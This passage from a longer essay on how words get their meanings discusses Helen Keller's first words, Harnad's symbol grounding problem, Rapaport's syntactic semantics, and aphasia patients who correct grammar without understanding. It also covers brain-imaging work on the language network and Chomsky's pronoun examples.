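Neither the student of torvels and dasks nor the man in the Chinese room knows what the words mean. Children usually learn their first word meanings too early to remember how. Helen Keller (1880–1968), who became a well-known American writer, learned most of hers at the age of six, and both she and her teacher described how. Her case has since been used as evidence in the debate over whether symbols can get their meanings from other symbols or only from something that is not a symbol.

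### Before the pump

An illness left Keller deaf and blind at nineteen months. She had just begun to talk, and the only word she kept was a sound like "wah-wah", for water. In *The Story of My Life*, Keller listed some of the signs she used instead. She nodded for "yes" and pulled people for "come". To ask for bread she imitated cutting and buttering slices, and to ask for ice cream she imitated working the freezer and shivered. When she wanted to hunt for eggs she put her doubled hands on the ground, and her friend Martha Washington, the cook's daughter, knew what she meant. So Keller could already ask for things that were not there. Her signs were about eggs and ice cream, whereas the Chinese symbols, as far as the man in the Chinese room can tell, are not about anything.

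Anne Sullivan, a former pupil of the Perkins Institution for the Blind in Boston, arrived on 3 March 1887. She began spelling words into Keller's hand with the manual alphabet, in which each letter is a position of the fingers. She described the events to a friend in letters written within days, which appear in the American Foundation for the Blind's *Chapter III. Education*, though she made small changes to the wording before publication. Keller soon learned to copy "doll" and "cake". When Sullivan tried "card", Keller stopped after the first two letters, made her sign for eating and pushed Sullivan towards the door to fetch some cake. Sullivan attributed this to association. Keller also confused "mug" and "milk". She pointed to the mug when she spelled "milk", and imitated pouring or drinking when she spelled "mug". On 3 April Sullivan thought that Keller still had no idea what the spelling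 meant.

### At the pump

On the morning of 5 April, while she was washing, Keller asked for the name of water by pointing to it and patting Sullivan's hand. After breakfast Sullivan took her to the pump-house, hoping to clear up the confusion about the mug and the milk. She had Keller hold the mug under the spout, and as the cold water ran over one of Keller's hands, she spelled "water" into the other. Keller dropped the mug, stood still, and spelled the word several times. Then she asked for the names of the ground, the pump and the trellis, and finally for Sullivan's name, which Sullivan spelled as "Teacher". She learned thirty new words within a few hours. Five days later Sullivan wrote that Keller was dropping her old signs as soon as she had words to replace them.

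About fifteen years after the event at the pump, Keller wrote that she had grasped "the mystery of language" there. She remembered confusing "mug" with "water", but Sullivan wrote in her letters that the words were "mug" and "milk". Keller also warned that fact and fancy looked alike in her earliest memories.

The change was probably less sudden than either account suggests. In her list of the words Keller knew by 31 March, Sullivan marked four that Keller had asked for: "eye", "finger", "toe" and "head". The same list includes "water", which Sullivan called a new word five days later. Keller also learned eight words on 1 April, so she was already learning faster. Sullivan and Keller both interpreted what happened at the pump as Keller's discovery that everything has a name. There is better evidence that her behaviour changed. Before the pump, Sullivan rewarded correct spelling with bits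 of cake, and Keller seemed glad when lessons were over. Afterwards, Keller asked for the name of everything she touched.

At this point Keller had the beginnings of a vocabulary and almost no English grammar. She learned to make sentences later, partly by putting the label "doll" on her doll, laying the doll on the bed, and arranging labels for "is", "on" and "bed" beside it. She learned words before grammar, whereas the student of torvels can build sentences but has nothing to label.

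### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The student of torvels might ask for a dictionary. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) imagines someone who has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each unknown symbol they look up leads to more unknown symbols. Harnad thought this would be very difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though codebreakers can do something similar with ancient scripts because they already know a language and have a good idea what people are likely to write about. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, even if the whole of Chinese literature were added to the dictionary.

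Words in a book mean something only because readers understand them. Harnad asked how symbols could have meanings for the system that uses them, without an outside reader to supply them, and called this the symbol grounding problem. It is a problem only for people who want to explain minds, since an automated dictionary can be useful without understanding its entries.

Harnad's dictionary argument resembles Searle's Chinese room, but Harnad drew a narrower conclusion. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he was criticizing only programs that follow explicit rules, not neural networks, and that he hoped the grounding problem could be solved.

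The usual answer in 1990 was that symbols need only be connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad replied that explaining the right way is nearly the same task as explaining cognition. This seems fair. Attaching a camera to a computer is easy compared with getting the computer to tell a horse from a donkey at any distance and from any angle. He proposed to build up to words in three steps:

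1. The system forms copies of the patterns that things produce on its senses. By comparing these copies it can judge whether two things look the same and how similar they are.
2. It reduces the copies to the features that reliably separate, say, horses from mules and donkeys. It can then give every horse the same name. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.
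3. It combines the names. If "horse" and "stripes" already have this connection with perception, "zebra" can mean "horse with stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one.

Harnad thought a label has meaning only when it can combine with others into statements that are true or false, so the first two steps do not by themselves produce meaning. A system that prints "horse" whenever a horse appears has only attached a label. On this view, grammar or something like it is part of what gives words their meanings, but it is not enough on its own.

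Harnad still defends the symbol grounding problem, but *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), a written conversation with ChatGPT, limits it to words that stand for things, such as "cat". Words such as "if" have only uses, which formal rules can describe. Harnad also argues that Searle's method of checking for understanding, in which a man carries out the program by hand, fails with a robot. The man can do everything a conversational program does, but sensing and moving aren't computations, so he can't carry them out by hand. This is a good answer to Searle's story of a man inside a robot. That man only handles the symbols that come from the camera, so he doesn't do everything the robot does, and his failure to understand is weak evidence that the robot doesn't understand.

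### Rapaport's argument for symbols alone

Searle's reply to anyone who adds sensors is, in the words of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, that they supply "just more Chinese". Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, accepts this and draws the opposite conclusion. Everything that reaches a person's mind through the senses is also just more symbols, he argues, and people understand, so symbols must be enough. Step by step, the argument runs:

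1. Take two sets, one of words and one of the things they stand for. Meaning consists of relations between the two sets.
2. By a definition from the philosopher Charles Morris, relations between two sets are a matter of semantics, and relations within a single set are a matter of syntax.
3. Nobody has direct access to the things themselves. What Keller had was an inner representation of water, which her sense of touch produced. She also had an inner representation of the finger-spelled word.
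4. Both representations belong to a single set, the contents of her mind. The link between them is therefore a relation within one set, and so it is syntactic.
5. A computer can store representations of both kinds and the links between them. So symbol manipulation can be enough for meaning.

"Syntax" here does not mean grammar. Rapaport's example is research suggesting that people represent numbers in three ways: as a sequence of words, as written numerals and as a kind of mental number line. He says the line gives the words and numerals meaning, although neurons encode all three.

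He also responds to the dictionary objection, arguing that a brain is as much a closed system as a dictionary, since everything we learn about the world ends up as patterns of firing neurons. He accepts that we understand one set of symbols through another that we already understand, and that this must stop somewhere. He thinks it stops at a set whose members we understand only through their relations to one another.

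Keller is Rapaport's main example. Before the episode at the water pump, she made the finger shapes for "doll" without knowing that they formed a word, which Rapaport regards as a good description of pure symbol manipulation. At the pump, she felt water on one hand while the word was spelled into the other, so both reached her through touch. He agrees that she had linked words with things before, but he thinks she gained the concept of a name at the pump.

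Rapaport illustrates this with Cassie, a program that stores information as a network of linked points. One point stands for water and another for wetness, and each has a link to an English word. Cassie uses these links to print "Water is wet", but it can store facts only about points, not about links. So it can use the word "water" without storing the fact that "water" is a name. He then adds a point for the naming relation itself. Cassie can now store and print the fact that "water" is the name of water. Rapaport leaves it to future research to get Cassie to add such a point by itself.

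This is a plausible account of what Keller learned, though a child who asks for the name of her toe seems to have some idea of naming already. Rapaport also discusses the psychologist Herbert Terrace's suggestion that trained apes use signs to get things, whereas children name a tree just to show that they have noticed it. Keller's early signs were mostly requests, so Terrace's distinction may describe the change better. Rapaport wonders why wanting the thing should stop a sign from being a name for it, and a request for cake is certainly about cake, though the distinction may matter for other reasons.

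### The link from the mind to the world

Suppose somebody gives the student of torvels a second list of symbols, with "torvel" linked to "K7" and "dask" to "K12", and says that these are the inner representations of torvels and dasks. The student now has words, representations and links between them in one set, but still doesn't know what a torvel is. Keller's representation of water differs from "K7" because water produced it. Rapaport himself describes perceptions as mental images caused by external objects. If that is what makes them representations *of* those objects, then causes outside the network provide the meaning that he attributes to the links inside it.

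He anticipates something like this and says that if the relations that matter are with things outside, a computer could have them too. That is right, but it is an argument for a computer with senses, which Harnad would accept, not for the claim that symbol manipulation is enough.

Rapaport's other answer is that the network must be much larger. He describes looking at a diagram from a Japanese version of Cassie and feeling like the man in the room. He thinks he could make sense of such diagrams if he had enough of them. But he would do so as an adult with a language and decades of experience, which is the case Harnad considers difficult rather than impossible. The same is true of Rapaport's example of learning what library catalogue numbers mean by using them, since he could walk to the shelf and look at the book.

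He also leaves open whether the diagrams would fit only one interpretation. John McCarthy told him that he would eventually reach the correct one. If several fitted equally well, the network alone would not determine whether one of its symbols was about water or about something else with the same pattern of relations.

### What Keller brought with her

Keller was in some ways the opposite of the man in the Chinese room. He gives perfect answers without knowing what they are about, while she had plenty to communicate but very few words. Rapaport concedes that the gap between them is large, because the man passes the Turing test and Keller could not have done so in March 1887.

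Keller had touch, smell, taste and strong wants, and she had been able to see and hear for her first nineteen months. Her teacher, Sullivan, spelled into her hand all day and could tell what she was attending to. Sullivan later argued, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, that people can use language intelligently only if they have something to talk about, and that this comes from experience. But none of these things was sufficient. The family dog, Belle, also had a body and appetites, and Keller tried and failed to teach her to spell "doll" with her claws.

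The case does give some support to the idea that words can supply meanings. When Keller asked what love was, Sullivan pointed to her heart, and Keller guessed that it was the sweetness of flowers or the warmth of the sun. A day or two later, Keller was puzzling over a mistake in a string of beads when Sullivan touched her forehead and spelled "think". Keller took this to be the name of what was going on in her head. Sullivan then explained love by comparing it to clouds, which people cannot touch, although they feel the rain. Keller also learned to use words for sights and sounds, at first in a "parrotlike" way, according to her editor John Macy. So words explained a good deal to her once some of them had meanings from another source, as we would expect from Harnad's example of the zebra. "Think" is slightly different because Keller connected it with something she noticed in herself rather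 than something she could touch.

According to The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), people often cite Keller as evidence that language is the best path to machines as intelligent as humans. Her case is weak evidence for this because she never had to learn from language alone. We need other evidence to tell whether text alone could ground a language model's words.

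### Use, causes and inferences

Whether Harnad or Rapaport is right depends on what it is for a word to have a meaning, which philosophers disagree about. A machine would have to meet different requirements under each of three kinds of theory.

A *use* theory, of the kind on McGinn's list, would require a machine to use "water" as speakers do, but it is unclear how much this includes. Searle's room qualifies if only conversation counts, but it fails if proper use includes bringing a glass of water when somebody asks for one, and the machine then needs a body. People also disagree about simple cases. Terrace denied that pressing the keys of a cash machine amounts to a sentence meaning "Please machine give cash", and Rapaport asked why it doesn't, since this is what the keys do.

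On a *causal* theory of meaning, like Dretske's, a machine would need senses to mean water by "water", or some less direct connection with water, perhaps through people who have touched it. Keller's inner representation of water clearly has such a connection. The theory has trouble with words like "unicorn", since there are no unicorns to cause anything, and with mistakes. If a donkey at dusk causes somebody to think "horse", a causal theorist has to explain why that thought is false and not a true thought about horses-or-donkeys-at-dusk.

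On an *inferential* theory, the meaning of "water" is its role in reasoning, such as the step from "this is water" to "this is wet". A machine would need the right network of inferences and perhaps nothing else. Rapaport's view depends on this theory, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly suggests that meanings may be grounded in other symbols.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows how inferential and causal theories conflict. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers looks and feels like water but has a different chemical composition. Rapaport says that a Helen Keller on that planet would have meant the same by "water" as ours did, the cool something flowing over her hand. A causal theorist would say that the two girls were talking about different liquids, although nothing in their minds differed.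 The causal view seems to better describe what their words refer to, while Rapaport's perhaps better describes what each girl understood.

Inferential theories also make a word's meaning depend on many other beliefs. Rapaport's son, at about eighteen months, sometimes used "water" for any liquid and "Bambi" for any videotape, so these words had different roles for him than for his parents. If every difference in related beliefs counts, hardly any two people mean exactly the same thing by a word. Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman, count perception and action as part of a word's role, but on that view a machine would again need some contact with the world.

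| Theory | What gives "water" its meaning | What a machine would need | Does Searle's room qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Speakers' proper use of the word | The same use, possibly including actions | Yes, if conversation is enough |
| Causal | The right causal connection with water | Senses, or an indirect connection | Not without a suitable connection |
| Inferential | The word's role in reasoning | The right network of inferences | Possibly, depending on its rules |

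More symbols can supply the meanings that grammar lacks if an inferential theory like Rapaport's is right. On a causal theory, they can do so only if something already connects them with the world. As stated here, none of the theories requires experience. A causal theorist could add that only conscious perception connects a thought with water in the right way, as McGinn suspects. Keller's case can't settle this, because she was conscious before and after she learned the word "water".

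## Patients who correct grammar in sentences they do not understand

Some people with brain damage can still put words together grammatically, and a few will even correct a faulty sentence read to them, but they seem to have lost most of what the words mean. Helen Keller was in nearly the opposite position before she had words or grammar, because she already had plenty to communicate.

Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage. It usually affects speaking, understanding and repeating together, so most cases give little evidence about which of these abilities depends on which. Dissociations, in which one ability survives the loss of another, are more useful. In the transcortical aphasias, patients can repeat what they hear although other parts of their language have failed. Coslett, Roeltgen and colleagues (1987), in *Transcortical sensory aphasia*, describe patients with the "sensory"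 form as having poor comprehension and fluent but empty speech. Patients with the "mixed" form also have poor comprehension, but they say very little unprompted.

Mixed transcortical aphasia is very rare. *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression* (López-Barroso, Paredes-Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier surveys in which doctors in Lausanne diagnosed it in 4 of 1,200 stroke patients and a study of Bengali speakers found 4 cases in 208. Three other samples of more than 200 patients each contained no cases. *Mixed transcortical aphasia* (Baumgaertner, 2015) summarised 15 case reports. The evidence therefore comes from few people, and many of the reports describe only one.

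### The patient who finished proverbs

The neurologists Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra published the best-known case in 1968. Carbon monoxide poisoning had destroyed most of a woman's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, on both sides, but spared the areas traditionally associated with speech: Broca's area in the frontal lobe, Wernicke's area in the temporal lobe, and the bundle of fibres that joins them.

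Whitaker wrote in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization* that the patient never started a conversation, did not answer questions, and gave no sign of understanding what people said to her. But she could repeat what they said with normal pronunciation. She still used stock expressions such as greetings, and if somebody gave her the first line of a song or proverb, she would supply the rest. Once, when somebody told her "Ask me no questions", she replied "I'll tell you no lies". She also learned songs from the radio that had been written after her illness.

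She completed songs and proverbs in the same way, so it is more likely that the first half of the saying simply prompted the second than that she meant her reply to be witty.

The case tells us little about grammar, though it is famous as an example of language without understanding. People can repeat a short phrase in a language they have never heard, and choirs sing in Latin without knowing any. Repeating and completing phrases requires a good memory for sequences of speech sounds, but may not require knowing which words are nouns. Whitaker accordingly described the patient as someone in whom the poisoning had isolated the sound system of language. She had less grammar than the student of torvels and dasks, who could answer "What glanks the dask?"

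It is also not clear that she understood nothing. Geschwind (1974) thought that perhaps the most important conclusion from the case was that comprehension is not a single ability, since she could complete phrases and make some other discriminations but not all. He mentioned other patients who understand very little and cannot follow an instruction to move an arm or a leg, yet respond very well to "sit down", "stand up" or "walk". Such patients understand only some sentences, or understand them well enough for only some purposes. This makes it difficult to say that anyone with aphasia has grammar but no understanding.

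### Repairing as well as repeating

In a 1976 report, "A case of the isolation of the language function", Haiganoosh Whitaker (not the Whitaker who summarised Geschwind's case) described a patient who corrected grammatical errors when repeating sentences but left semantic errors alone. Two years later, Davis, Foldi, Gardner and Zurif reported something similar in patients with transcortical aphasias. These patients repeated false or absurd sentences accurately but unknowingly changed sentences that contained agreement errors.

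In an invented example, a patient of this kind would repeat "The soup is reading the newspaper" unchanged but correct "The boys is reading the newspaper" to "The boys are reading the newspaper".

An echo or a tape recorder would repeat "the boys is" unchanged. To correct it to "the boys are", a patient has to recognise the sounds as English words, treat "boys" as plural and "is" as singular, and have some way of finding the form that fits. The patient does not need to know what a boy is to do this. The student of the invented language could make the same correction with "torvels" after learning that "torvel" is a noun.

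Coslett and colleagues explained how a patient might repeat with or without doing this. They distinguished two ways of repeating a sentence:

- **By word.** The patient recognises each word, which activates a stored record of it, and then says the word from that record.
- **By sound.** The patient breaks what they hear into speech sounds, holds these briefly in memory, and turns them straight back into speech. This works just as well for nonsense syllables.

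They examined the spontaneous speech and reading of four patients with transcortical sensory aphasia, and whether the patients recognised and corrected grammatical errors. They concluded that the diagnosis covers two conditions. Some patients have both ways of repeating, while in others the first way has broken down and they repeat by sound alone.

If patients repeat sentences by sound alone, fluent repetition is not evidence that their grammar is intact, even when the sentences are long. *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* describes a man who could not follow simple commands or name objects after a stroke, but often automatically repeated what people said to him. He could repeat speech much better than he could understand it. To tell whether his grammar was also preserved, we would need to know whether he corrected errors such as "the boys is" when repeating them.

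The stored records in the first route are an incomplete lexicon, because the patients have lost much or all of the words' meanings. They seem to have kept the part that grammar needs: which strings of sounds are words, what class each word belongs to, and what forms it takes.

### MB moves the faulty phrase

Most corrections of agreement involve a single ending, so patients may be relying on familiar pairs of words. English speakers have heard "boys are" many thousands of times and "boys is" much less often, so someone could replace the second with the first from habit, without applying a rule.

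Franco, Zampieri and Meneghello (2013), in *A-Bar scrambling in repetition in a case of mixed transcortical aphasia*, studied MB, an Italian man whose case is harder to explain in this way. He resisted repeating ungrammatical sentences accurately. He could repeat all the phrases in a sentence, even a complex one, but he tended to move the phrase containing the error, usually to the beginning of the sentence or another unusual position, such as just before the verb.

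A more detailed experiment confirmed that he moved only adjuncts and optional complements, the parts of a sentence that can be left out without making it ungrammatical. In "The girl cut the bread in the kitchen", for instance, "in the kitchen" is an adjunct and "the bread" is the object of the verb. He also spoke most of the moved phrases with a peak in pitch, as speakers do when they contrast one thing with another ("In the *kitchen* she cut the bread, not in the garden").

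Franco and colleagues took this to be a strategy that draws on grammar, specifically the part that deals with how speakers arrange a sentence for emphasis. Familiar pairs of words would not explain MB's behaviour, because he was making sentences with an unusual order and had to distinguish optional phrases from obligatory ones to do so. It is much less clear why he moved faulty phrases, since moving them does not repair them. Perhaps an unusual position makes an odd phrase more tolerable, but this is a guess.

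MB's use of emphasis slightly complicates the claim that he had grammar alone. Speakers normally emphasise a phrase because of what they want to get across. If MB did so too, he still had some idea of what a sentence is for. But if he stressed phrases only because they were in a position that Italian speakers stress, he was following another rule of form.

### "La ragazzo"

The most detailed numbers come from a 78-year-old Italian woman, TST, with transcortical sensory aphasia after a stroke. Dentella, Bertocci and Semenza (2021), in *Gender Agreement Processing in Transcortical Sensory Aphasia*, asked her to repeat phrases and sentences with errors of gender. Every Italian noun is masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives have to match it. "The boy" is *il ragazzo* and "the girl" is *la ragazza*, so *la ragazzo* is wrong, since it puts a feminine article in front of a masculine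 noun. There were eight tasks:

| Sample item | Literal English | Items | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *la ragazzo* | the (feminine) boy | 60 | 23 |
| *la biglietto* | the (feminine) ticket | 40 | 0 |
| *la bicchiere* | the (feminine) glass | 40 | 0 |
| *il ragazzo è alta* | the boy is tall (feminine) | 60 | 16 |
| *il biglietto è vecchia* | the ticket is old (feminine) | 60 | 17 |
| *il bicchiere è piccola* | the glass is small (feminine) | 60 | 14 |
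| *Francesco è alta* | Francesco is tall (feminine) | 40 | 9 |
| *Davide è bella* | Davide is beautiful (feminine) | 30 | 3 |

TST left at least three quarters of the 390 items unchanged, so she was far from reliable at correcting Italian, but 82 of the 96 changes she did make were corrections.

The sentences with an article, a noun and an adjective are the best evidence that she wasn't changing endings at random. Switching the gender of either word in the two-word phrase *la ragazzo* makes it correct. In *il ragazzo è alta*, she has to change either the last word alone or both of the others. She made 47 corrections in the three tasks of this kind, and only 14 changes in the entire study were not corrections.

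In 75 of the 82 corrections she worked from left to right, so that the gender of an earlier word determined the gender of a later one. This had a curious consequence. If a patient has already said *la* and then has to say something that fits, *la ragazzo* turns into *la ragazza*, and the boy becomes a girl. At most 7 of her corrections went the other way, so at least 16 of the 23 in the first task must have been of this sort. Somebody trying to preserve the speaker's message might well have kept the noun, which carries most of the information, and changed the article. TST's corrections made the phrase well formed and let the meaning go where it liked. (To be fair to her, nobody can say what the speaker of *la ragazzo* really meant.)

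She never corrected *la biglietto* or *la bicchiere*, although she corrected *la ragazzo* fairly often. It made a significant difference whether the noun referred to something living, but not whether its ending revealed its gender or whether it was a proper name. The journal version, *Corrective Repetition of Ungrammatical Gender Agreement Stimuli* (2023), concludes that she ignored the gender of inanimate nouns. On this interpretation, the endings of nouns such as *biglietto* only show which class of nouns they belong to, while nouns for people and animals carry gender themselves. She could still correct *il biglietto è vecchia* because the article and the adjective disagree, and she could match them without using the noun.

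This result seems at first to count against the idea that she had grammar without meaning. The words "boy" and "ticket" differ in what they stand for, so if that difference affected her corrections, she may still have known that boys are alive.

The patient may only have needed to know which words exist, a simpler explanation that the study does not propose. Italian has the word *ragazza* but not *biglietta*. Someone who always works from left to right can correct *la ragazzo* by changing the noun, but cannot do this with *la biglietto* without inventing a word. To correct it, she would have had to go back and change the article, which she hardly ever did with any phrase. A fair test would use animate nouns that have no counterpart of the other gender, or inanimate nouns that do.

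### How much this shows

These findings all come from individual patients, who are not a random sample because neurologists write up unusual cases. Even among the four patients Coslett and colleagues examined, the evidence pointed to two different conditions. This matters less than it would in a drug trial, because a single case can show that a person can have one ability without the other, provided the evidence for that case is good.

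Kempler, Curtiss and Jackson, who worked on language in Alzheimer's disease, raised a more serious objection in 1987, that the grammatical and semantic errors being compared were not matched. An error such as "the boys is" has one obvious correction, which changes one short word. "The soup is reading the newspaper" is much harder to correct, because the soup could become a man, the reading could become something that soup does, or the sentence could come from a children's story and need no correction.

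A healthy person asked to repeat "The soup is reading the newspaper" will also repeat it faithfully, so failing to correct an absurd sentence is no sign of failing to understand it. The evidence that these patients don't understand has to come from elsewhere, such as their failure to answer questions, follow commands or match words with pictures. A better repetition test would use semantic errors that are as small and easy to correct as the grammatical ones. For example, "She poured the tea into her cap" needs only one vowel changed. A patient who regularly corrected "the boys is" to "the boys are" but repeated "cap" unchanged would be much stronger evidence of correcting grammar without understanding than one who repeated the soup sentence unchanged.

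A poor score on a clinical comprehension test does not mean that a patient understands nothing. López-Barroso and colleagues studied four Spanish speakers who had mixed transcortical aphasia after strokes. When the researchers tested them months later, three had recovered to milder conditions and could understand single words, though two of these three still had trouble with sentences. All four still repeated well, and still sometimes echoed the questions on a comprehension test instead of answering them. A patient who echoes a question may still have understood it. Baumgaertner also points out that deliberate repetition is hard to tell apart from echolalia, the automatic echoing of other people's speech.

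Finally, agreement is a small part of grammar. Most of these experiments don't show whether the patients could still use word order to work out who did what to whom, which is perhaps grammar's most useful function. MB's selective rearrangements suggest that he had kept more of his grammar.

It seems fairly safe to say that some patients apply rules of grammar to sentences they understand little of. The evidence doesn't show that they understand nothing, but their limited understanding is enough to show that applying the rules doesn't depend on understanding the sentence, even in people who learned to do both together as children.

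### The language network

Brain imaging of healthy people gives a more general account of how grammar and understanding might separate. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) start from a network of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that they call the core language system. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, shows that this network responds when people listen to speech, read or speak, but not when they do arithmetic, listen to music, follow gestures or reason.

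They argue that this network by itself achieves only "shallow understanding", a representation of a sentence that draws only on knowledge of how people use words. To build it, the network has to recognise the words, work out how they go together, and combine them. "Deep understanding" means building a mental model of what the sentence describes and connecting it with the rest of what one knows. In their example, a man "transfers the wet glue" from one piece of wood to another, and someone with a deep understanding may picture him scraping the glue off with a knife, or pressing the two pieces together.

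Shallow understanding involves more than grammar. Activity in the network is similar for sentences that paraphrase each other, and for the same content in different languages, so it reflects more than the particular words and their order. But Casto and colleagues think this additional content consists entirely of relations between words, with no connection to anything a person has seen or done. They write that the network "only knows how people talk about" things, and compare it with early language models. In terms of the dispute between Harnad and Rapaport, it would be like a very good Chinese dictionary written in Chinese.

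Casto and colleagues' main evidence that the network processes sentences shallowly is that it responds about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to "Sally went to the park to walk her dog". If it checked sentences against knowledge of the world, we might expect its responses to differ. Casto and colleagues add that this shallowness is useful, because people need to take in false sentences and sentences about things they have never come across.

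The finding is good evidence that the network doesn't test whether a sentence is plausible, but weaker evidence that it has no grasp of what the sentence means. Two sentences can produce equally strong activity in a region that represents them differently. And if Chomsky's sentence does have a meaning, though an absurd one, a system that works out the meanings of sentences would have as much to do for that sentence as for the one about Sally.

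### Passing information on

If the language network can't produce deep understanding, some other part of the brain must. Casto and colleagues propose, in what they call the exportation hypothesis, that the network sends what it has extracted to other systems. These systems also work when no language is involved. One represents what other people think, while others deal with places, how physical objects behave, seeing, and moving.

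The best evidence is for the system that deals with other people's thoughts. A region towards the back of the right hemisphere, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responds strongly when people read about what a character believes. It doesn't respond to a similar passage that calls for an inference about a physical object. It responds even if nobody asks the reader any questions, and also when people watch silent films in which they have to think about what the characters have in mind. So the region isn't specialised for language, but reading a story engages it.

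For most other systems the evidence is thinner. Some regions that deal with physical reasoning respond more to verbal problems about objects than to verbal problems about people. The results for places are preliminary. Nobody knows whether a detailed description of a face in a novel activates the area that responds when we see a face. Some experiments have found no sign of export where one might expect it, and in one case the researchers concluded that people can understand descriptions of motion without using the visual areas for motion.

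Casto and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They also note that activity in one of the other systems isn't enough to show deep understanding, because a person may try to picture something and fail. There is also no agreed way to measure from behaviour how deeply someone has understood a sentence. This is a real weakness, because it makes it hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. If somebody explains a sentence well but shows no activity outside the language network, a defender can always say that the understanding must have been shallow. Testing the hypothesis would first require a measure of depth that doesn't rely on brain scans.

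### Reasoning without language

If language and reasoning use different parts of the brain, a person should be able to lose language and still reason. Casto and colleagues report that even severe damage to the language areas can leave people's grasp of concepts intact. They infer that these areas can't be essential to knowing about the world or reasoning about it. They rely partly on a 2021 study by Ivanova (one of Casto's co-authors) and others, which concluded that the language network responds to events shown without words but is not required for understanding them.

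People with severe damage to the language areas may show the reverse of the dissociation in Haiganoosh Whitaker's patient, who could handle the form of a sentence but not its content. They may lose the form, and with it the ability to understand the content through words, but still understand the same content in a picture. For example, they may know that dogs chase cats but not understand someone who says so.

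This doesn't mean that language contributes nothing to thought. Casto and colleagues point out that we learn much of what we know through language, and deny only that we have to keep that knowledge in the language network afterwards. Adults who lose language have already used it for decades, so these cases don't show how someone who never had language would reason. Keller's early life is a little closer to that situation.

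The four Spanish speakers are an example of preserved reasoning in transcortical aphasia. López-Barroso and colleagues gave them Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern, and all four scored in the average range. Three of them had recovered much of their language by then, but the fourth still had severe mixed transcortical aphasia. That patient could repeat sentences well and solve visual puzzles but couldn't use language to communicate properly. The test is fairly easy, though, and all four patients had impaired working memory.

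### Do the patients fit the account?

One possible inference from these findings together is that patients with transcortical aphasia have a working language network that has lost its connections to the rest of the brain, which would leave them with only shallow understanding. Casto and colleagues do not base their argument on these patients.

The idea behind this inference dates to at least the 1940s, when the neurologist Kurt Goldstein suggested that transcortical sensory aphasia results from damage to the relation between the instruments of language and the rest of the mind. The inference also explains what Davis and colleagues saw, since a network that doesn't check sentences for plausibility would correct agreement errors but let absurd sentences through. It also explains the Spanish speaker with severe aphasia and an average score on the puzzles, who appears to have both language and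 reasoning but too little communication between them.

The main problem is anatomical. The explanation needs the language areas to be intact but cut off, and this is true of some patients, such as the man with echolalia, whose stroke spared the language areas. But López-Barroso and colleagues describe the evidence for isolation as "scant and elusive". Other doctors have seen mixed transcortical aphasia after a single stroke in the frontal lobe or in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, and after damage to large parts of the language areas themselves. Bellin, Menardi and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced disconnectomic analyses reveal repetition pathways*, studied a woman who could still repeat although they estimated that her stroke had disconnected two of the three branches of the main bundle of fibres between the language areas. In some patients the language network may be damaged rather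 than isolated, with the right hemisphere doing the repeating.

The echoing may also have a different cause. Healthy people who hear a question suppress any urge to repeat it and answer it instead. Patients who have lost some of the brain's general control over behaviour may fail to suppress that urge. This could explain why they echo and why they finish other people's proverbs, but not why they correct grammar or why their comprehension is poor, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

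If the language network represents a sentence and its paraphrase in the same way, a patient with an isolated network might be expected to paraphrase now and then, for example by replying "The dog was chased by the boy" to "The boy chased the dog". But the patients here are known for staying close to the original wording, and when TST departed from it, she changed the gender of words without regard to the sense. That looks more like grammar plus a stock of word forms than like shallow understanding in the full sense that Casto and colleagues give the term. However, a patient who is trying to repeat a sentence exactly has no reason to paraphrase it, so the test would have to ask for paraphrases.

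Geschwind's patient had lost most of the cortex outside the speech areas, so her language network probably had little left to export anything to. We therefore can't tell from her case whether she failed to understand because the connections were missing or because the regions they led to were.

A direct test is conceivable. The region that responds to stories about people's beliefs also responds to silent films about them. If the exportation hypothesis and the isolation account are both right, then in a suitable patient this region should respond normally to the film and hardly at all to the story, while the language network responds normally to the story. Such patients are rare, and keeping one still and quiet in a scanner would probably be even harder than finding one, because they tend to repeat what they hear.

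These findings don't imply that the patients lack consciousness. López-Barroso's patients were awake and cooperated with hours of testing. In Block's terms, such patients lack access to a sentence's content, because it doesn't reach the systems that would use it for reasoning or action. Their experience may be a separate matter. A familiar sentence might sound perfectly normal to them even though they have no idea what to do about it, or it might sound like a foreign language they happen to pronounce well. It is hard to find out which, because the obvious method is to ask them, and they may not understand the question.

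## Native speakers: grammatical rules nobody can bring to mind

Some patients with aphasia apply rules of grammar to sentences they hardly understand. Healthy native speakers understand the sentences, but usually have no idea what rules they are applying. Noam Chomsky has used this pair of examples since the 1980s:

- The men expected to see them.
- I wonder who the men expected to see them.

In "The men expected to see them", the word "them" can't refer to the men. With "I wonder who" in front, it can. English speakers notice this at once, although the extra words don't mention the men, and very few could say why it happens. A rough explanation is:

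1. "See" needs somebody to do the seeing, even if the sentence doesn't name anybody next to the verb.
2. In the shorter sentence the men expect to do the seeing themselves, so it contains a hidden clause, "the men see them".
3. "Them" can't refer to the subject of its own clause, which is why "The men saw them" is never about men who saw themselves.
4. In the longer sentence the person who does the seeing is "who". The men are outside the hidden clause, so "them" can refer to them, as it can in "The men expected Mary to see them".

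Linguists state the rule more carefully and disagree about the details. The rule doesn't depend on what the nouns and verbs mean. In "The torvels expected to vude them," "them" can't refer to the torvels, even though "torvels" and "vude" are made-up words.

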